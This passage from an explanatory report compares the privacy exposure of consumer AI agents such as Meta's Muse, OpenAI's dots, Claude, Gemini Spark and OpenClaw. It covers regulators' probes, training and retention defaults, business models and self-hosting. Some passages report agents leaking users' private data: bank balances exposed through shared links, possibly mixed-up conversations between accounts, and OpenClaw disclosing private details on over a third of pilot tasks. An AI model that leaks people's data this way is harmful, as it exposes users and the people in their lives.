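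Elsewhere in Europe, Spain's data protection authority issued guidance on agentic AI in February 2026. That month, the Dutch authority warned people not to run OpenClaw on computers that hold sensitive data. Muse reached the EU only on 7 December, so European regulators have barely begun to examine its design. Ireland's regulator would normally lead a cross-border GDPR case against Meta, because Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin.

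Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced a multistate investigation of Meta's AI agent Muse on 23 November. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Montana has demanded documents on how Meta uses Muse data, on Muse's pages about people in users' lives, and on minors' use of Muse. Meta has 30 days to answer. Montana hasn't named the other states. The investigation also covers reports that Muse exposed bank balances across accounts through shared chat links, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy*.

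Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes posts in which some Meta employees raised a related concern, asking whether Muse was mixing up conversations between accounts. If a mix-up exposed a European user's passport photograph to another user, Meta would normally have to notify the regulator within 72 hours under Article 33 of the GDPR. The posts and the investigation justify questions, but neither establishes that Meta broke the law.

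In June 2026, a group of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about its handling of consumer and health data, among many other subjects (Goddard, 2026, *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, quoting The Wall Street Journal). OpenAI announced dots three months later, so the subpoena can't have been a response to them.

Meta's $17 billion settlement with US states in August has little bearing on what the law requires of consumer AI agents. According to AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states* (2026), it ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, although some websites have described it as a privacy settlement.

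### What campaigners want, and how the companies answer

Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, wants training on user data to be opt-in for everyone. Its article *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* examines OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which left training on by default for ordinary consumers but not for business customers. The group argues that people shouldn't need a guide to turn it off. The business default supports this argument because it shows that OpenAI can offer an agent without training on users' data by default. OpenAI could reply that businesses pay more and that it needs some real conversations to learn from. The group also worries that governments will seek access to the data that agents collect. Making training opt-in would reduce that risk only slightly.

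In *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American group, suggests that Meta built Muse to collect as much data as possible. Schroeder also warns that the word "agent" may make people believe the program has a duty to serve their interests. The second point is stronger. A human agent, such as a lawyer, usually owes the client loyalty, but a program isn't a legal person and can't owe anyone a duty. The company's duties come from its contract and from the laws above, which mostly don't require it to put the user first. Lawmakers could create such a duty, which might forbid an agent from requesting a passport photograph mainly to benefit its maker.

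The companies usually answer that users are in control. The National (2026) reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, described Muse as safe, secure and private, and that Zuckerberg said people choose which services to connect and can disconnect them at any time. OpenAI made a similar claim about ChatGPT agent, which asks for confirmation before important actions. Google told Information Age that it doesn't train its foundational models on personal content from Gmail's Gemini features.

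Google's answer directly addresses reuse, which the other two omit. Giving users control doesn't satisfy Article 5 or Maryland's law, because both require a company to limit what it asks for even if the user would agree to it.

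## How much does the choice of product change a user's exposure?

The product determines where a user's data goes and which company's promises cover it, but most products leave connectors and settings to the user, and these often matter just as much. Two people who give agents the same errands can have very different exposure if one uses a work account whose data the provider doesn't train on and the other uses a personal account with training turned on and ten services connected.

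### Seven agents compared

The table compares terms for personal accounts in early December 2026, unless a cell gives another date. "Check" marks a point that users should confirm with the provider before connecting anything. The Gemini Spark row is mostly based on Google's terms for the Gemini app, which may differ from Spark's own. The Apple row describes the design Apple published in 2024 for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its devices.

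| Agent | Where it runs | Training on by default? | Retention | What users can delete | Human review | Advertising use | Can memory be switched off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Meta's cloud | Yes | Check | Messages and notes, separately | Meta can access standard machines | Meta says conversations stay out of its ad systems | Check |
| dots | OpenAI's cloud | Yes | Up to 30 days after a chat's deletion, with exceptions | Chats or a whole dot, but not single dot memories | Yes, for four stated reasons | OpenAI says it doesn't share chats with advertisers | Partly |
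| Claude with email | Anthropic's cloud | Yes (2025 terms) | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off (2025 terms) | Chats and single memories | Check | Anthropic promised no ads in February 2026 | Yes |
| Gemini Spark | Google's cloud | Yes | Up to three years for chats that reviewers have seen | Chats and memories | Yes | Check | Check |
| Apple's assistant | The user's device and Apple's servers | No | None on Apple's AI servers after a request | Check | Only recordings that users agree to share | Apple says none | Check |
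| Instinct | The company's servers | Check | Copies of email can outlast disconnection | Copied data, in the settings or on request | Check | Check | Check |
| OpenClaw | The user's computer or a rented server, often with a provider's model | Depends on the model provider | Files stay until the user deletes them | Local files | Depends on the model provider | Depends on the model provider | Yes |

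A "check" isn't evidence of bad practice, but if a provider can't say how long it keeps a user's email, the user has a good reason not to connect it.

The training setting for dots is called "Improve the model for everyone". According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), OpenAI says the setting covers the actions a dot takes and data from connected apps. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* adds that restrictions on some apps can keep their data out of training, but it leaves much of the detail to other documents. A user who keeps the setting on may therefore struggle to work out whether a particular email could enter training, and would find it much easier to switch the setting off.

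The choice of email provider can also matter. Under Google's developer rules, apps that read Gmail through its official connection may not use the messages for advertising or to train general-purpose AI models, and the developer's employees may read them only in certain circumstances. These rules apply whichever company makes the agent, but they help only if companies follow them or Google catches those that don't. The rules may not cover a message that a user pastes into a chat.

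The products also differ in how much of their memory users can inspect. Muse's users can open its files. Claude's users can edit or delete single memories and choose whether it remembers sensitive topics (Bonifacic, 2026, *How to edit Claude's memory*). In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, Gemini's memory list showed none of the facts it had stored, but Google has since added a Memory summary. *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) describes it as a single window showing what Gemini remembers. Someone would have to repeat the audit to find out whether the summary is complete.

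Dots offer less control over memories. OpenAI says users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories". OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a new dot begins with context from ChatGPT's memory. Someone who has confided in ChatGPT for two years should review that memory before creating a dot.

OpenAI lists four reasons why authorised staff and contractors may open a user's content: investigating abuse or a security incident, providing support, handling legal matters and improving its models. Opting out of training removes only the last of these. That can still make a practical difference, since a September headline read *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations*. OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want anyone to review. Users can follow that advice when typing into a chatbot, but not when they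 connect an inbox, because they don't control what other people write to them.

### Who pays for the agent

An agent's maker can earn money from advertising, subscriptions or a share of transactions, and each gives it a reason to want different data. An advertising company benefits from knowing a person's interests, and a company that takes a cut of purchases benefits from knowing what that person is about to buy. A subscription business mainly needs to keep its customers, who have a reason to stay if the agent knows them well.

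Meta combines all three. Muse has a free tier and two paid ones, Zuckerberg hopes to take a cut of transactions, and advertising funds most of what Meta does. Meta says Muse's conversations don't reach its ad systems, but since December 2025 it has used conversations with its Meta AI chatbot to personalise advertising in most countries. Meta also warns on a help page that the chatbot may still mention a deleted detail if the user has discussed it recently. Someone who moves a sensitive conversation from Muse to Meta AI may therefore lose protection, even though Meta runs both products.

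OpenAI has also started showing ads in ChatGPT. It says it doesn't sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers. That promise is useful, but it still allows OpenAI itself to use conversations to choose ads. For example, a florist could pay to reach people planning weddings without seeing any chats. When OpenAI announced the ads in January 2026, it limited them to its free and cheapest plans. Dots require a more expensive plan, so their users may see no ads.

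Yang, Iqbal, Figueira and colleagues (2026), in *PROMPTPET*, expect AI agents to follow the pattern of earlier online services, whose owners built user profiles to improve the service and then used them for other purposes. They note that some agents have already added advertising and tracking. This history is a good reason to be cautious, though we can't tell from it what any one company will do.

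Paying for an agent doesn't necessarily prevent the company from reusing the user's data. OpenAI trains by default on the chats of people who pay for personal plans, and Anthropic did the same under its 2025 terms. Subscription revenue reduces a company's need for advertising, but the company still wants data to improve its models.

Meta has made privacy a centrepiece of Muse. In *Meta's new motto*, Fried (2026) calls this a major shift for a company that grew by using customer data extensively. Some people will not trust Meta whatever it promises. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) quotes Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant who wouldn't give Meta this much access because of how it has handled data in the past.

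Zuckerberg has also promised an optional version of Muse whose data "even Meta can't access". If it works as described and outsiders can verify it, it would address Jarrow's objection better than any policy could, because users would no longer have to rely on Meta's restraint. That version would also be more private in this respect than some agents from companies with no advertising business.

### Personal and business accounts

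The type of account can matter more than the company. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, or from its API, which lets other software use its models. It does train on content from personal accounts by default, even though both kinds of customer may use the same model for the same task.

People might connect their personal inbox to an agent at work to keep their email out of model training, but their employer may have access to the account. In ChatGPT Business, administrators can't automatically see members' ordinary private conversations. In eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces, however, authorised administrators may see conversations and records of what an agent asked a connected app through OpenAI's compliance system. An employee who uses a work agent to summarise personal email could therefore leave a record of a medical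 appointment that their employer can read.

A personal account with training turned off is usually better for private errands than a work account. It lacks some of the protections in a business contract, but it doesn't involve the user's employer.

### When Anthropic changed its policy

A product's terms can change after someone has chosen it. Until August 2025, Anthropic's rule against training on ordinary Claude chats set it apart from its main competitors, and some people presumably chose Claude for that reason.

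Anthropic then announced that it would train on chats from its Free, Pro and Max plans unless users opted out. Existing users saw a notice with a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training, which was already on. Anyone who clicked the button without noticing the switch allowed training on their chats. The change didn't cover business customers, the API, or old chats that users never resumed.

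If users left training on, the provider keeps their chats for five years instead of 30 days, so thieves, employees and courts also have about 60 times as long to access them. Users can still keep a chat out of future training by deleting it.

Anthropic handled some of this reasonably well. It announced the change in advance, asked every existing user to choose, and let users change their choice later. It also said that it wouldn't train on raw content from connectors, such as a document in Google Drive, unless it was copied into the conversation. It is less clear whether that exception covers an email summary that Claude writes in a chat.

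But users who missed a small switch lost the protection that had distinguished Claude. More than a year later, *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) still reported that most major chatbots trained on consumer conversations by default. Someone who connects an inbox to Claude should check the current setting rather than rely on their memory of Anthropic's policy.

### Running an agent at home

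People who don't want to trust any of these companies can host an agent themselves. Besides OpenClaw, MK describes another popular open-source option, Hermes Agent. Some hobbyists run their agent on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a pack of cards.

The user then has practical control of the agent's files and can read every note, delete any they dislike and make a backup. No company can suddenly change the memory settings or discontinue the agent.

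However, a Raspberry Pi is far too weak to run a leading language model, so the agent normally sends its requests to a model provider. Suppose it summarises 40 new emails every morning. The software fetches the emails and sends their text to the provider, whose model writes the summary. The notes stay at home, but the provider receives the text of all 40 emails. Yang and colleagues explain that the provider needs this text in readable form for the model to produce a useful answer.

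Self-hosting an agent still improves the terms on which the model provider handles the user's data. Self-hosted agents usually reach models through an API, and OpenAI doesn't train on API content by default. The provider also receives only what the agent includes in each request. But an agent that summarizes the user's email every day would, over a year, send the provider nearly every email the user received.

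A user who runs a smaller model on a powerful home computer can keep their emails from leaving the house, but has to buy the hardware and accept a less capable agent. That agent may miss the one urgent email in 40 that a summary is mainly meant to catch.

Another way is to disguise requests before sending them. Yang and colleagues built a program, PromptPET, that uses a small model on the user's side to find sensitive details. The program then removes each detail, makes it vaguer, replaces it or surrounds it with plausible decoys. If it adds decoys, it can filter the irrelevant material out of the reply.

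The decoys help because a request can reveal private information even after names and numbers are removed. In one of the paper's examples, a 35-year-old in Mountain View with a recent diagnosis of depression asks for a nearby therapist. Software could remove the age and the town, but the request would still reveal the person's mental health. In tests on real chatbot requests, a profiler recovered an average of 1.93 labels about the user's interests and circumstances from each request, even after software had removed the identifying details. The decoy method gave 45.3% more privacy than removing details or making them vaguer.

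That result is promising for single questions, but protecting an inbox is much harder. The researchers didn't test multi-turn conversations or a provider that compares requests over time. A decoy diagnosis might fool a profiler once, but it would be less convincing if the real one came up every week.

The biggest drawback of self-hosting is that the user is responsible for security. They have to install updates, protect the tokens that give access to their accounts, check any add-ons and make sure that strangers can't reach the agent over the internet. A company with a security team can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, while a self-hosted agent may stay vulnerable until its owner installs the fix. If the agent runs on a rented server, the hosting company also becomes one of the parties handling the user's data.

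Self-hosting also does little to stop an agent from disclosing private information. In the pilot by Staab and colleagues, OpenClaw leaked private information on more than a third of its tasks. Even if a user holds all the files, the agent can still tell a landlord too much. Self-hosting suits people who already know how to run a server and enjoy doing it. For most others, a large provider with training turned off and few connectors is probably safer.

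### One person, three set-ups

Suppose someone wants a reminder before their passport expires and a short summary of their inbox each morning. They could do this in three ways.

- **Everything on.** They connect every account the agent supports, leave training on and upload a photograph of the passport.
- **Read-only mail.** They let the agent read email but not send it, switch training off, connect nothing else and type in the passport's expiry date.
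- **No agent.** They put the reminder in their calendar and read the inbox themselves.

The scores below run from 0 (no meaningful addition to the person's exposure) to 3 (a large addition). They are judgements rather than measurements.

| Part of exposure | Everything on | Read-only mail | No agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is within reach | 3: mail, messages, bank, photos and passport | 2: the whole mailbox | 0: one date in a calendar |
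| How long it is stored | 3: notes and copies from every account | 2: summaries and notes about email | 0: until the user deletes the entry |
| Who can see it | 3: the provider, reviewers and anyone the agent writes to | 2: the provider, and its staff in some cases | 0: the calendar company |
| What else it is used for | 3: training, suggestions and personalisation | 1: personalisation | 0: nothing new |
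| Whether the user can withdraw it | 3: not from a trained model | 2: yes, but in several steps | 0: yes, in one step |

The second set-up scores lower than the first in every row. The score falls most for reuse, because the provider no longer trains on the person's data. It falls much less for reach, because the agent can still access years of email, including any passport scans.

Read-only access also prevents an agent that misreads a request from emailing private data, such as a bank statement, to the wrong person. Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, advises against letting Claude send messages without approval.

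Withdrawal scores 2 because deletion can take several steps. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) describes OpenAI's instructions for completely removing a detail from ChatGPT's memory. The user has to delete every chat, archived chat and file that contains it, then the memory summary, and disconnect any app that could supply it again. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. If a user deletes the memory but leaves the chats, ChatGPT may create the same memory again when they next turn the memory feature on.

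The first set-up is the most convenient. Its agent could detect that a passport will expire too soon for a trip, fill in the renewal form and reply to an urgent message. With the second, users have to write replies and start the renewal themselves. The third provides no summary. A summary that saves ten minutes a day would save about 61 hours a year, and many people would reasonably give up some privacy for that.

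Unlike the summary, the passport reminder works just as well in a calendar, and typing the date takes less than a minute once every several years. The person could put the passport in the calendar and then decide whether the summary alone justifies giving an agent access to the mailbox.

Changing the product would affect these scores less than changing the set-up. If the person uses Gmail, a read-only agent from Google would add less exposure than one from another company. A dot would be harder to correct, since its user can't delete individual memories. A self-hosted agent with a local model could keep the email at home, but the person would become responsible for the agent's security. Each of these choices affects one or two rows, while moving from the first set-up to the second improves all five.

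The second set-up is possible on several products. GeekRadar describes separate settings for what Muse reads and whether Meta uses conversations to improve its models. Dots separate the two in a similar way. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes rules that users can write for their dot and a separate check before it acts. A cautious Muse user could easily have less exposure than a careless user of a product with a better reputation.

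### How people choose

Download figures show that many people want an agent, but they are weak evidence of how people weigh privacy. Muse quickly passed 10 million accounts, but Meta advertised it heavily and gave it away. OpenAI at first limited dots to its more expensive plans and opened them to Plus subscribers only on 2 December. Muse would probably have attracted more people even if everyone had preferred OpenAI's privacy terms.

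Users' online posts suggest that they think mainly about errands. ABC News describes one person whose Muse found and cancelled forgotten subscriptions and another whose Muse negotiated a cheaper internet bill. These users could see how much money they had saved but couldn't easily see what data the agent had kept.

Studies of other products help explain why privacy has less influence than people say it should. In the Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023), 56% of US adults said they frequently agreed to privacy policies without reading them. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for an invented social network. Of these, 74% skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms that required them to hand over their first-born child.

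People appear to use privacy information when it is short and they see it while choosing. In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai, Egelman, Cranor and colleagues, 2011), participants shopped online using search results that displayed privacy ratings. Those who saw clear ratings tended to buy from the more private shops, and some paid a little extra to do so.

Nobody offers such a rating when people choose an agent. In December 2026, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, proposed a standard document describing how an agent's memory works. The aim is for people to be able to compare memory systems "the same way you compare cars" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *Memory should be sovereign, and measurable*). Mozilla calls the draft "long-form", so most buyers would probably ignore it too, but it could still be useful if reviewers turned it into a simple score.

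### What individual choice can't fix

A user's exposure can change even after they have read every policy, because companies change their products as well as their terms. On 2 December, OpenAI gave dots the ability to log in to websites with a user's saved passwords. The user approves each login, and OpenAI says that the model never receives passwords from the password manager 1Password, but the dot then stays signed in until the session expires. Anyone who decided in November that dots were safe enough was assessing a product without this access. It is sensible to check the settings again whenever a company announces a major new feature for its agent.

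Memory also makes it harder to switch agents. After a year, an agent may have stored a user's allergies, writing style and children's schools, and a new one would have to collect this information again. A user who dislikes a change in the terms might stay to avoid the trouble.

Companies have begun to make switching easier. In March 2026, Google launched a tool that moves memories from rival assistants into Gemini. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes Google's demonstration, in which the user pastes in a "User Onboarding Memory Log" and adds it with one click. This makes users less dependent on any one company, but copying a profile doesn't delete the original, so two companies will have it unless the user also clears the old account. Gaertner points out that such a log contains a system's interpretations of what the user meant, so the new agent may repeat the old one's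 mistakes. Users would do well to read the log and delete the sensitive or wrong parts before pasting it.

Finally, people can't choose which agents their friends use. The person who settled for a calendar entry still exchanges email with people who connected everything. Time found that Muse writes pages about its users' contacts, so that person may appear in them. People also can't count on their friends to be careful with their data. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) found that MIT students were much more willing to provide their friends' email addresses when offered a free pizza, and an agent that saves someone an hour a week is a much stronger incentive.
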